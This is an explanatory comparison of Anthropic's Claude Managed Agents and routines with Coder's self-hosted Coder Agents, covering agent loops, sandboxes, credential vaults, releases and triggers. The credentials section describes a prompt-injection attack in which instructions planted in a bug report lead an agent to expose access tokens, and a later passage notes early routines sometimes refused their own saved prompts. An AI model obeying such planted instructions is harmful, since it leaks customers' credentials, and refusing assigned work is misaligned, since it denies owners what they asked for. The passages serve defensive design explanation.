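# Anthropic-hosted Claude agents and Coder's self-hosted Coder Agents compared (2026)

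## Which products are being compared?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work, such as fixing a bug or writing tests, rather than only suggesting code for a person to paste in. Companies increasingly run these agents on servers instead of developers' laptops, often unattended, and must choose whose servers to use. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, sells agents that by default run on its own machines. Coder, a much smaller company, sells an agent that runs on the customer's machines.

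### How a coding agent works

Coder's documentation gives the example of a developer asking an agent to find and fix a crash in a company's login service, where the program tries to use a value that does not exist. After the developer types the request, a program called the agent loop (many engineers call it the harness) combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to a language model. Running the model to produce its next output is called inference. For large models this takes expensive specialised chips, so most companies buy it from a provider.

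The model can only return text, so it cannot open a file or run anything itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for an action such as searching the code for the function in the crash report. The loop has the search carried out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The next tool calls might be to read the faulty file, edit it and run the tests, in that order. If a test fails, the loop sends the model the error message with the rest of the conversation, and the model tries another edit. The task might finish with a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the main code. The loop stops when the model answers without another tool call.

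A model can write wrong or destructive commands, so they run in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container with its own copy of the code. The model doesn't connect to the sandbox directly. Coder's *Architecture* describes a set-up in which every command passes through the loop and the model provider never communicates with the sandbox.

The last part is stored state. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the conversation has to be stored elsewhere, and a task that lasts for hours also has to survive a crash or a lost connection. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the company's solution as an append-only log with an entry for each model call, tool call and result. Coder keeps the equivalent in a database, where the conversation remains even if somebody deletes the sandbox.

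These terms are fairly standard. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* also describes the harness as the software that coordinates models, tools, permissions and the place where commands run. "Control plane" is a looser term for the servers that manage agents, hold their settings and assign work to them. In Coder's product, those servers also run the agent loop.

Inference, the loop, state and the sandbox can be on different computers. When a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, everything except inference usually happens there. Moving the rest onto servers lets the agent work while the laptop is shut, but it also makes the location of each part a separate decision. The contents of any file the agent reads go to the inference provider as part of the conversation, so putting the sandbox on the customer's own machine does not by itself stop source code from leaving that machine.

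### Anthropic and Coder

Anthropic makes its money by selling access to Claude, through an API (an interface that other software calls) or through subscriptions to its apps. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can run on a developer's own machine or on Anthropic's servers, where developers use it through a browser.

Coder is a company founded in Austin, Texas, in 2017, and its main business is development environments. SiliconANGLE explained in *Coder secures $90M investment to optimize development environments* (2026) that a programmer who joins a project needs not only a code editor but also other tools and colleagues' modules, which all have to be installed and work together. With Coder's software, an administrator writes a template once, and each developer gets a ready machine from it, which Coder calls a workspace. The customer runs the whole system in its own cloud account or data centre.

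On 1 April 2026 Coder (2026) announced a $90 million investment round led by the investment firm KKR, with Qube Research & Technologies (QRT) and Uncork Capital also taking part. KKR and QRT are also customers, so their praise for Coder in the announcement comes from investors. KKR had rolled Coder out to more than 500 engineers, and QRT to half of its staff of over 2,000. Coder also reports that KKR went from no AI-assisted code to making more than half of its commits (saved changes to code) in Coder-managed environments. The second figure doesn't measure AI use, because a person can write a whole commit in a Coder workspace without AI.

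Coder's customers were already running other companies' agents, including Claude Code, in their workspaces. Coder therefore hosts Anthropic's agent and has also competed with it since May 2026.

### What each product is for

Claude Managed Agents is a set of APIs for companies that want to build agents of almost any kind without writing the agent loop or operating the sandboxes. The customer's developers define the agent (its model, instructions and tools) and write the application that sends it work. Each run is called a session. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Managed Agents*, presents coding as one of several uses. Sentry, which sells debugging tools, uses the service for an agent that writes patches, while Rakuten has agents in sales, marketing and finance. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) gives part of the case for buying a loop instead of building one: a loop is based on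 assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve.

Claude Code routines let developers have Claude Code repeat a job while they are away. A routine consists of a saved prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connectors. Connectors link a claude.ai account to services such as Slack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of giving agents outside tools and data. A routine starts on a schedule, on a call from other software, or when something happens on GitHub. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes a routine that takes the top bug from an issue tracker at 2 a.m. every day, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Anthropic's documentation now calls routines "scheduled tasks", but the API and some menus still use the old name. The old name is less ambiguous, because Anthropic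 also has scheduled tasks that run on the user's own computer.

Coder Agents is a chat interface and an API that a company's developers use to give coding work to an agent on the company's own infrastructure. The company's administrators choose which providers' models it uses. Coder wrote the agent itself rather than repackaging Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The product is intended for banks, healthcare organisations, government agencies and others whose rules restrict outside services. Some of them need air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Much of the early use seems to have been automated, since Coder (2026) reports that nearly 70% of workloads during the beta came through the API, though it gives no totals.

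These products are not direct equivalents. A company that picks Managed Agents still has to build an application around the agent, whereas routines and Coder Agents are finished coding products. However, a routine belongs to one person's claude.ai account, and its owner cannot share it with teammates, while a platform team sets up Coder Agents for a whole organisation.

The Anthropic product to compare with Coder Agents therefore depends on the job. For a nightly bug fix, it is a routine. For a company building its own automated engineering service, Managed Agents is a closer match, especially since Anthropic added scheduled deployments. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes these as a way to start sessions at set times. Coder Agents is hardly an option for an agent that reads contracts.

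Coder Agents can use Claude, so choosing a product does not settle the choice of model. Coder also still supports customers who prefer to run Claude Code itself inside a workspace (Coder, 2026). Other companies offer self-hosting too. InfoQ's *Coder Agents Enable Running AI Coding Workflows on Self-Hosted Infrastructure* gives as its main example Cursor, a coding tool whose cloud agents can also run on a customer's infrastructure.

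### Releases from April to November 2026

Most of these products are unfinished, according to their makers. Anthropic labels its least settled features "research preview" and those at the next stage "beta". "General availability" means the seller considers a product ready for production use and fully supports it.

- **8 April.** Anthropic launched Managed Agents as a public beta, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents to speed up AI agent development* (2026). It is still in beta, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, though every API account has access by default.
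- **14 April.** Anthropic released routines as a research preview, and they have not left it.
- **6 May.** Coder released Coder Agents in beta, with no usage-based limits through September.
- **19 May.** Anthropic added two features to Managed Agents at a developer event in London, an occasion that Digital Applied (2026) covered the same day. With self-hosted sandboxes, tool calls run on the customer's machines while the agent loop stays with Anthropic. MCP tunnels let an agent reach tools inside a private network that has no public address. The sandboxes remain in beta and the tunnels in research preview.
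- **7 August.** Anthropic opened self-hosted environments for Claude Code as a public beta on its Team and Enterprise plans, a release that Kazue (2026), in *Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives*, tried out on a rented Amazon server. Whole Claude Code sessions then run on the customer's machines. Anthropic keeps the queue of waiting sessions, and a program called a runner, which the customer installs, picks them up.
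- **2 September.** Coder announced Agent Relay, which lets another company's cloud-hosted agent, Cursor's to begin with, run its commands inside a Coder workspace. It was in private preview at that point, according to The Next Web's *Coder launches Agent Relay with SpaceXAI*. In Coder's *Agent Relay* documentation it has moved on to beta, and Coder advises customers to test it in a staging deployment first.
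- **9 September.** Coder Agents became generally available.
- **12 November.** Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer runs the entire Managed Agents service, including the loop and the session history. Customers have to ask their Anthropic account team for access. Claude itself still runs outside the customer's network, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, points out.

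The contrast between "hosted Claude" and "self-hosted Coder" was fair in May but is now out of date, because each company has moved towards the other's approach. Managed Agents now comes in three forms, which Cornelißen's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) distinguishes by who hosts the sandbox and who hosts the service: Anthropic hosts both, the customer hosts only the sandbox, or the customer hosts both. Anthropic's announcement of the November beta, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), explains that some teams wanted the whole service in their own environment and until then had to build the platform themselves. Coder's May release kept the agent loop on the customer's side, but four months later the company was also selling Agent Relay, a way to work with a loop that stays in another company's cloud.

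Coder Agents is the only one of the three main products to have reached general availability. That label is Coder's own judgement, but the company reports specific improvements to support it: a more durable agent, a stabilised API for background jobs, and extended access controls and auditing. Routines are still in preview, and Anthropic warns that their behaviour, their limits and the API that starts them may change, although it undertakes to keep the two most recent earlier versions of that API working after each breaking change. A company that connects a routine to its deployment system today should expect to update the integration later.

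The table describes the default form of each product, before a customer adopts any self-hosting options. Coder Agents has no default model provider, so administrators have to configure one. In its May press release, Coder (2026) advertised that the product keeps source code and prompts inside the customer's network, but this is true only if the customer also hosts the model. With an outside provider, prompts leave the network, as they do with Anthropic's products.

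| Product | Inference | Agent loop | Stored state | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Code routines | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Coder Agents | Provider of the customer's choice, or the customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

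## How does Claude Managed Agents run an agent?

In the default form of Claude Managed Agents, the customer's developers use the API to define an agent and an environment, then start a session on Anthropic's servers.

In this API, an agent is only a saved configuration that specifies the model, the instructions (the system prompt), the tools, and optionally some MCP servers, which are programs that offer more tools. An environment specifies which software packages the sandbox contains and which network addresses the code inside can reach. A session pairs an agent with an environment. Anthropic explains that every session gets its own sandbox, even when many share an environment, so simultaneous runs don't interfere with each other's files.

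Agents have version numbers. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, a new session uses the latest version unless the developer names an older one. A team can therefore try a rewritten prompt in a few sessions while the rest keep the old one. Developers can also change the model or add a tool for a single session without saving a new version.

### From the first request to the result

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Managed Agents* uses a very small job as its example: Claude has to write a Python script that calculates the first 20 Fibonacci numbers and stores them in a file. The developer creates the agent, the environment and the session with one request each. Creating the session does not start the work unless the request also contains the first message. Normally the application sends the task afterwards, as what the API calls an event, and keeps a connection open to receive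 the events that come back. Anthropic's servers then do the following:

1. They add the task to the session's log and prepare a sandbox from the environment's configuration.
2. The agent loop sends Claude the task, the system prompt and the list of tools.
3. Claude returns a tool call that writes the script, and the loop has the sandbox save the file. Another tool call runs the script, and one more checks the output file.
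4. Each tool call and result goes into the log, and the application receives updates while the agent works.
5. Claude reports that the file is correct and makes no further tool call. The session becomes idle, and an event tells the application so.

When a session is idle, the application can send another message, and the agent continues with the same conversation and files. The application can also send messages during a run to redirect or interrupt the agent. A session becomes "terminated" only if somebody archives it or an error makes it impossible to continue, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. Deleting a session also deletes the files the agent made in it, so in this example the application would have to download the script first.

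Larger jobs go through the same steps. In *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces*, Anthropic engineers Bhat and He (2026) demonstrated an agent that investigates why a shop's checkout suddenly became ten times slower. They uploaded the application's logs and limited the sandbox's network access to one MCP server, which supplied performance metrics and a list of recent software releases. The agent searched the logs with a shell command in the sandbox. It then used the metrics and the release list to find when the slowdown began, read the code change from that time and returned a probable cause.

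### The first version and its problems

Anthropic originally put the log, the agent loop and the sandbox in one container, an isolated environment for running software, according to its April 2026 engineering post. This was simple to build because the loop could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design connections between separate services.

However, if a container failed, the whole session was lost, because the log was inside the container. Containers that stopped responding were also hard to repair. Engineers could watch a session's event stream, but a bug in the loop, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same there. To find the cause, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often also held a user's data. Anthropic concluded that it essentially had no way to debug these sessions.

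The design also caused trouble for customers who wanted Claude to work on systems in their own private cloud networks. Anthropic had written the loop assuming that everything it worked on was in the same container, so these customers had to connect their networks to Anthropic's or run the loop themselves.

### Separating the log, the loop and the sandbox

In the current design, the log has its own durable storage, the loop holds nothing that must survive a crash, and the sandbox is separate from both. The six calls that connect these parts are internal to the service, so a customer's developers do not need to use them.

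| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends a tool call from the loop to a sandbox or another tool, and returns the result as text |
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session's log |
| `getEvents()` | Reads a chosen part of the log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new loop for an existing session |
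| `getSession(id)` | Gives the new loop the session's log |

The `execute` call is deliberately general. It takes a name and an input, and returns text. According to Anthropic's engineers, the loop has no information about whether it is calling a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. This is also why a customer's own machine can replace Anthropic's sandbox. One loop can also use several sandboxes, but the model then has to choose where to send each piece of work. Anthropic began with a single container partly because earlier models could not make that choice well.

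`getEvents` is meant for long tasks, whose records can outgrow the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Developers usually have the model summarise the conversation or remove old tool results, but either method can lose a detail that matters later. In Managed Agents, the loop can shorten what it sends to Claude while the log keeps the full record, and it can reread earlier events, such as those that led up to a particular edit. The loop still has to retrieve the right detail at the right moment. Anthropic leaves the method to the loop because Anthropic cannot predict what future models will need.

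One such method had already become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers made the loop reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and Bhat and He reported that with the newer model the resets added delay and sometimes threw away useful cached text. Because the loop is now separate, Anthropic can remove a fix like this without rebuilding the sandboxes or the stored sessions.

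### What happens when a part fails

Suppose an agent is fixing the login crash described earlier. It has edited the faulty file and started the tests when its sandbox dies. The `execute` call fails, and the loop passes the failure to Claude like any other tool error. If Claude retries, `provision` creates a new sandbox from the same recipe. The conversation is intact because it is stored outside the sandbox.

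The edited file may be lost if its container has to be replaced. Anthropic's post describes how to replace a container, but not how to recover files that existed only in the old one. Anthropic has since explained that it saves a checkpoint of a container when the session becomes idle, which would not cover edits made during the current run. Claude would probably have to repeat the edit, using the tool call in the log.

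Now suppose the sandbox is fine but the loop crashes during the tests. The service uses `wake` to start a new loop, which fetches the log with `getSession` and continues from the last recorded event. The old loop wrote events to the log with `emitEvent` as it ran, so the log already contains the bug report, the search and the edit. The customer's application does not have to do anything. While the service retries after a temporary error like this, the API shows the session as "rescheduling".

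Anthropic's post does not discuss what happens if a command finishes in the sandbox but the loop crashes before the result reaches the log. The new loop would find a tool call without a result, and the agent might run the command again. This is harmless if the command runs tests, but it could also send a customer the same email twice. Developers should therefore make commands with outside effects safe to repeat.

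### Why responses start sooner

The separation also shortened the wait at the start of a session. Anthropic measures this wait as time to first token, which runs from when a session accepts work until the model produces the first piece of its response. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

In the single-container version, inference could not begin until the container was ready. Every session had to copy the code repository, start the container's software and fetch pending events from Anthropic's servers, even if the user's question needed no code. The loop can now call Claude as soon as it has the pending events from the log, and a session waits for a sandbox only if it needs one. The slowest sessions probably improved most because container set-up accounted for more of their delay.

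These are Anthropic's own figures, and according to the write-up of Bhat and He's talk, they come without the absolute times, workload, number of sessions or model settings. A 60% reduction could mean four seconds instead of ten, or 0.4 seconds instead of one. The measurement also stops at the first token, so it does not show how much sooner a task ends. A user waiting in a chat window will notice the difference, but it hardly matters for a bug fix that runs overnight.

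Anthropic has given inconsistent accounts of when the sandbox starts. In April it said the sandbox starts only when a tool call needs one, and Pogorelec said the same in November. In June Anthropic wrote that the sandbox starts in parallel with Claude's reasoning, and that sessions without tool calls skip it. According to Anthropic's current instructions for developers, the sandbox starts as soon as the session exists, so that the first tool call does not have to wait. In every version, Claude can respond before the sandbox is ready, which produced the improvement. An early start suits coding agents better because they almost always need a sandbox.

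### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An agent that opens pull requests or reads a company's issue tracker needs credentials, usually access tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords). The first version kept these credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote, where an attacker could steal them through prompt injection. The attacker would plant instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a bug report. These only had to get Claude to read its own environment settings. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

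Anthropic decided to keep tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. A common defence is to give each token very limited permissions, but Anthropic did not want to depend on this because it involves guessing what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting better.

While setting up the sandbox, the service uses the Git repository's token to copy the code. It also connects the token to the sandbox's local Git settings so that Claude can fetch and push code without handling the token. The April post does not explain how the token stays hidden from other programs in the sandbox, and an ordinary Git configuration can contain a token in readable form. In June, Anthropic listed GitHub tokens among the credentials it keeps in a separate store, which would solve this problem.

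That store is called a vault, and it also holds the credentials for MCP tools. If Claude calls a tool that posts to Slack, the request goes to a proxy, a server outside the sandbox, with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the Slack credential from the vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the agent loop has the credential. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends one vault for each end user. The application specifies the vault when it creates a session, so an agent working for Alice posts from her Slack account.

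Many command-line tools do not use MCP and instead read a key from an environment variable, a named setting on the machine where they run. Anthropic later extended vaults to cover these tools. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, which the service replaces with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox. The developer can list the hosts that may receive the key, and a request to any other host carries only the placeholder.

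This does not work with every tool. Some of Amazon's cloud tools, for instance, use the key to calculate a signature inside the sandbox. They would use the placeholder instead, and Amazon would reject the request. Other tools exchange a key for a temporary token, which arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make that exchange themselves and put the token in the vault.

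In an April review, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki concluded that the design eliminates token theft through prompt injection. This seems right for MCP credentials, but the temporary tokens are an exception. An attacker may also not need to steal anything, because a misled agent can still ask the proxy to post to Slack, and the proxy will use the real credential. Anthropic limits its promise to MCP tools and "supported API calls", so Pogorelec recommends checking any service that the agent reaches in some other way.

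### Memory, outcomes and multi-agent work

Anthropic has since added several features, including memory, which lets an agent keep information from one session to the next. Another feature, called dreaming, is a scheduled process that reads past sessions for recurring mistakes and preferences and then edits the memory. Dreaming changes what the agent can look up later but does not retrain the model.

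With outcomes, the developer writes a rubric that defines a successful result. A separate grading agent compares the work with the rubric, and the working agent tries again if the work falls short. The process can stop before the work succeeds if the agent uses up its permitted attempts, although Bhat and He described it as continuing until success. An application has to check the grade, because a finished session may not have met the rubric.

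A lead agent can divide a job among other agents. In Anthropic's example of an investigation, other agents search the release history, error logs, metrics and support tickets at the same time. Each agent has its own conversation, which keeps thousands of lines of error logs out of the lead agent's context window. But all the agents share one sandbox, its files and the session's vault credentials, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. Two agents that edit the same file could therefore overwrite each other's work.

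The lead agent can have at most 25 of these conversations open at a time, and the agents it delegates to cannot delegate further. For larger jobs, it can write a program that runs many agents in the background and combines their results. An agent can also consult another model, at least as capable as its own, for advice on a plan or for a final review.

Outcomes and multi-agent work began as research previews. Anthropic's current overview now lists them as part of the ordinary beta, along with memory and scheduled runs. Dreaming is still listed as a research preview that customers have to request. Managed Agents is also available through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several companies. Anthropic's *Articles* page dates that version's public preview to 2 December 2026.

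## How does Coder Agents run an agent?

Coder Agents runs the agent loop on the customer's own servers, inside Coder's control plane. The control plane is a single program that also serves Coder's dashboard and API, so a company that already uses Coder does not have to install another service. Coder calls each conversation with the agent a chat, which is roughly equivalent to a session in Managed Agents.

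### From the prompt to the result

For a task such as fixing the login crash, the steps that Coder documents work out like this:

1. The control plane saves the developer's request in its database and marks the chat as running.
2. A chat worker, the part of the control plane that handles chats, claims the chat.
3. The worker streams the conversation to the model the developer has chosen.
4. The model returns text, reasoning or tool calls. In this case it would first ask for a workspace and then for a search of the code.
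5. The control plane carries out the tool calls, connecting to the workspace if necessary, and sends the results to the model.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat while the model reads the faulty file, edits it and runs the tests.
7. When the model answers without a tool call, the control plane marks the chat as waiting for the next message.

Coder calls this sequence a turn. A developer can type another message during a turn, but the control plane queues it until the turn ends. According to Coder's overview page, however, the message arrives after the current step. If messages do wait until the turn ends, a developer who sees the agent editing the wrong file has to stop it, because a correction would arrive too late. Managed Agents accepts new directions during a run.

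### How the control plane reaches the workspace

A small background program in the workspace, the workspace daemon, carries out the control plane's requests.

The daemon always opens the connection to the control plane, which then sends its requests back through the same tunnel. The customer can therefore block all incoming connections to the workspace. Developers' editors and web terminals already use this tunnel, though with different protocols from the agent, so a company whose developers can reach their workspaces has no new ports to open.

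The workspace also needs no connection to a model provider, because only the control plane calls the model. An administrator can limit the workspace's network access to the control plane and the company's Git server. By default, an agent's workspace has the same network access as one a developer creates by hand.

Coder describes the workspace as free of AI-specific software. The agent loop and the model keys are outside it, but the workspace daemon now does some work for the agent. According to Coder's *Extending agents*, the daemon looks for instruction files, skills (sets of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for them) and a list of MCP servers. It starts any MCP servers that run as local programs and sends the control plane a snapshot of everything it found. A chat keeps its initial snapshot until the user refreshes it, so editing the instruction file during a task does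 not change the agent's rules before then.

### Creating a workspace only when needed

A chat can begin without a workspace. For example, the model can answer a question about the best way to handle retries in Go code from the conversation alone. Fixing a crash requires files and commands, so the model calls a tool that creates a workspace. It may also create one to answer a question if it needs a tool or information that a workspace would supply.

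The agent picks a template from those the developer has permission to use. It chooses based on the template's name, its description and the beginning of its README file, and does not read the code that defines the machine. Coder's *Getting started* recommends descriptions that name the language, the repository and the installed tools, such as "Python backend services for the payments repo". A template called "Default" gives the agent no useful information, so it could end up on a machine without the right compiler. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the workspace themselves when they start a chat.

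Creating the workspace is the main source of delay at the start of a task. If it takes more than a minute, Coder suggests keeping a pool of prebuilt workspaces, which the customer has to keep running while they are idle. Even then, the agent may start before its skills and MCP tools have loaded, because the daemon sends nothing until the machine's startup scripts finish.

Coder starts a workspace only when something needs it, whereas Managed Agents now starts a sandbox as soon as the session exists. Coder's approach uses fewer machines when people mostly ask questions, but a bug fix has to wait for the full set-up unless a prebuilt workspace is available.

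### Tools, sub-agents and plan mode

| Tools | Where they run | What the agent can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace tools | Workspace | Read and edit files, run shell commands, check or stop running processes, attach a file to the chat |
| Platform tools | Control plane | Compare templates, create, start and stop workspaces, ask the user questions, present a plan |
| Orchestration tools | Control plane | Start sub-agents, send them messages, interrupt them and collect their results |
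| Web search | Model provider | Search the internet, if an administrator has enabled it |
| Skills and MCP tools | Depends on the tool | Follow a team's own instructions and use outside services |

Coder says the agent can act on the control plane only through these tools and has exactly the same permissions as the user who sent the prompt.

The main agent in a chat can give independent tasks to sub-agents, each with its own context window. In Coder's example, an agent documenting a repository assigns the backend, frontend and infrastructure code to separate sub-agents. General sub-agents can change files, while "explore" sub-agents only read them. An experimental type operates a desktop using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

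As in Managed Agents, sub-agents cannot start their own sub-agents. They also cannot create workspaces, so they presumably share the main agent's workspace and could overwrite each other's edits.

Plan mode lets developers approve the agent's plan before it changes any code. The agent inspects the repository, asks questions and writes a plan into a file. The developer can then select "Implement plan" to return the chat to normal mode. Until then, the tools for writing and editing files work only on the plan file.

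In plan mode, the agent can still run shell commands so that it can clone repositories and search code. Shell commands can also overwrite or delete files, and Coder describes no separate restriction that prevents this. Plan mode makes accidental edits less likely, but teams can't rely on it to be read-only.

### Long conversations and deleted workspaces

Administrators set a summarisation threshold for each model, as a percentage of its context window. When a conversation passes the threshold, the agent summarises the older part and adds the summary as a new message. Users can still read the original messages, but the control plane no longer sends them to the model. Users can also request a summary with `/compact`, or use `/clear` to start afresh without one.

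The loop in Managed Agents can reread earlier events, but Coder's list of built-in tools includes none for rereading old messages. If a summary leaves out a detail, a Coder agent probably has to find it again in the code or get it from the user.

The chat is in the database, so if somebody deletes the workspace, the agent can create a new one from the same template and continue from the last Git branch.

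The code itself is less safe because it is in the workspace's file system. If the agent has repaired the login service but not pushed the change to the Git server, deleting the workspace destroys the repair. The agent would have to redo it from the record, much as Claude would after losing a container. Administrators can reduce this risk by using the system prompt shared by all the company's chats to tell agents to push their work regularly.

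### Who operates the loop

Coder and Anthropic both run the loop outside the sandbox, store the record separately and can create a sandbox after the conversation has started. Both wanted to keep credentials away from the code the model writes. Coder also had customers who did not want the machines holding their source code to have access to outside model providers.

The main difference is who keeps the loop running. In the default form of Managed Agents, Anthropic's service starts another loop if one crashes. With Coder Agents, the customer's platform team is responsible for the control plane. Bryson's *Coder at TFDx re:Invent 2026* describes a reference design that Coder presented at an Amazon conference. In that design, the control plane runs on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, a system for operating containers, and each workspace is a pod, a small group of containers.

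Bryson noted that the presentation didn't cover what happens to running agents when the control plane fails, and that nobody had asked about it. Saved conversations should survive if the database does. But no chat can continue without the control plane, so one failure could stop every agent in the company. Coder's *Architecture* explains how to recover from the loss of a workspace but not from the loss of the control plane.

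Every Managed Agents session gets its own new sandbox, whereas a Coder workspace belongs to the developer who started the chat. The developer can open the workspace in an editor, look at the agent's changes and finish the work by hand. A chat can also use a workspace the developer already has, which is convenient but puts the agent on the same machine as the developer's unfinished work.

### Connecting a model

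Coder advertises that the agent works with any model provider, but an administrator has to connect each one first. Coder's *Models* lists connections for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Amazon Bedrock, as well as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, two services that pass requests to many companies' models.

Another connection type, "OpenAI Compatible", works with any server that accepts requests in OpenAI's API format. Much of the software for running open-weight models uses this format, so a company can connect a model running on its own hardware. The administrator enters the server's address and a key, then adds the model's exact name and context window size.

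Coder checks that the address is valid, but not that the server supports the requests the agent will send. The agent cannot use GitHub Copilot, for example, because Copilot requires a token that only an official Copilot program can obtain. A self-hosted model must also produce reliable tool calls, because the agent cannot act in the workspace without them.

Developers choose from the models administrators have enabled, and can switch models when they continue a chat. They cannot add providers, but an administrator can let them use their own keys for existing providers. Administrators can also assign models to particular jobs, such as a cheap one for sub-agents that only read code and another for writing summaries. The main agent can also choose a model for an individual sub-agent.

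Some features depend on the model provider. Web search works only with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and the experimental desktop control requires an Anthropic or OpenAI model. Coder Agents also includes Claude-specific code that marks the parts of a prompt Anthropic can store and reuse at a lower price.

Using one loop for models from several companies probably reduces quality. Anthropic adjusts its loop to the behavior of particular Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early. Coder is unlikely to adjust its loop as closely to each model it supports.

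### Running Claude Code or Codex in a workspace

A company can also run a third-party agent inside its Coder workspaces. Coder's *Run Self-Hosted Agents in 2.33* describes templates that contain both Claude Code and Codex and can let the user choose between them.

The agent loop then runs in the workspace, next to the code. The workspace needs the agent's software, model credentials and a network connection to the model, none of which Coder's native agent requires there. The loop stops when the workspace stops. The central settings for the native agent's prompts and tools do not apply, so Coder offers AI Gateway, which handles authentication and records prompts and tool calls, and Agent Firewall, which restricts what the agent can reach and do inside the workspace.

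The main reason to accept this extra work is to keep an agent that developers already know and the workflows they have built on it. A team that depends on Claude Code also gets the loop that Anthropic develops for its own models. Coder presents this arrangement as a path to its native agent, which it has an interest in promoting. That agent can read skills and instruction files from the places where Claude Code and Codex users keep them, which makes the move easier.

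A company can use both kinds of agent, even in the same workspace. Agent Relay adds a third option, in which the agent's loop runs in Cursor's cloud.

### What changed between beta and general availability

The basic design stayed the same from the beta in version 2.33 to general availability in version 2.37. Coder introduced the fixed snapshots of workspace instructions in version 2.35.1. Version 2.36 added manual summaries and a slider for how much reasoning the model does, according to Coder's *Manage secrets, spend, and sessions in 2.36*. Coder also replaced the beta's tool for stopping a sub-agent with one that lets the main agent interrupt the sub-agent's current turn and leave it ready for further messages.

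Version 2.37 changed more for administrators and for programmers who had connected their own software. Coder lists these changes:

- **API.** The chats API moved from an address marked "experimental" to the regular one. Programmers had a month to update their software before version 2.38 removed the old address.
- **Organisations.** Models and MCP servers now belong to an organisation, Coder's term for a division within one installation. Coder moved existing settings to the default organisation, and administrators had to set up the others themselves.
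- **Spending limits.** Coder removed the agent's built-in limits in favour of budgets in AI Gateway. It did not transfer the old limits, so customers without a licence for AI Gateway lost enforcement altogether.
- **Coder Tasks.** Coder disabled this older feature for running agents, which Coder Agents replaces. Customers who still need it can stay on version 2.34 while Coder supports that release.

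The same version gave every member of an organisation access to the agent by default and let administrators exclude it from particular templates. It also introduced a limit on how many agents can run at once, which is five on the Community and Premium licences.

Coder now calls the product production-ready but still warns that it may change between releases. During the beta, Coder's *Getting Started* warned that the API, behaviour and configuration might change between releases without notice. The current guide omits "without notice" and tells administrators to read the release notes before they upgrade. In the notes for version 2.37, Coder advised enterprise customers without a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing) to install its latest stable release instead while it refined the new one.

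## What starts an unattended run, and what limits it?

An unattended run starts from a schedule, a script or an event, with nobody there to answer questions or stop mistakes, so its owner has to decide in advance what the agent may do. Anthropic builds the triggers into routines, while a company using Coder Agents normally starts runs from its own software through an API.

### What a routine contains

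A routine's owner chooses its prompt, GitHub repositories, connectors, model and cloud environment. The environment determines the network addresses a run can reach, its environment variables and the packages a setup script installs. Every run begins with a fresh copy of each repository, so a nightly routine that should not repeat yesterday's work has to check the repository, the issue tracker or some other outside record to see what was done.

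Anthropic calls the prompt the most important part, because Claude has to work from it alone. A prompt such as "Look at the new bugs" leaves Claude to guess what the owner wants. A better one would tell Claude to label every issue from the past day and post a list to a particular Slack channel. According to the blogger Sébastien's *Claude Code Routines* (2026), Claude received the saved prompt in early versions as an untrusted background notification and could refuse to act on it. Claude now receives the prompt as its assigned task.

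### The three triggers

A routine can have several triggers. One that reviews pull requests might run every night, when a deployment script calls it, and whenever a colleague opens a pull request.

To schedule repeating runs, the owner picks a preset such as hourly or weekly, or writes a cron expression, a compact notation for repeating times. Anthropic rejects any expression that would start runs more than once an hour. Runs set for the start of the hour can begin several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests a time like 9:07. A plain cron expression uses UTC, so a job set for 9:00 a.m. runs at 4:00 or 5:00 a.m. in New York. The owner can also schedule a single run, for example to remove a temporary setting two weeks after a release.

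Claude Code's local scheduled tasks, unlike routines, need the owner's computer to be awake. If the computer is asleep when a task is due, the app skips that run and does one catch-up run later. Anthropic warns that a 9 a.m. task might then run at 11 p.m.

Each routine with an API trigger has its own address and token. Other software starts a run by sending a request to that address, and can include up to 65,536 characters of text, such as an error report. The token can start only that routine and gives no access to data, according to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*. The reply arrives as soon as the session exists, before the work is finished. Every successful request creates a new session, even if it repeats an earlier one, so a monitoring tool that resends an alert after a lost reply would start a second agent on the same bug.

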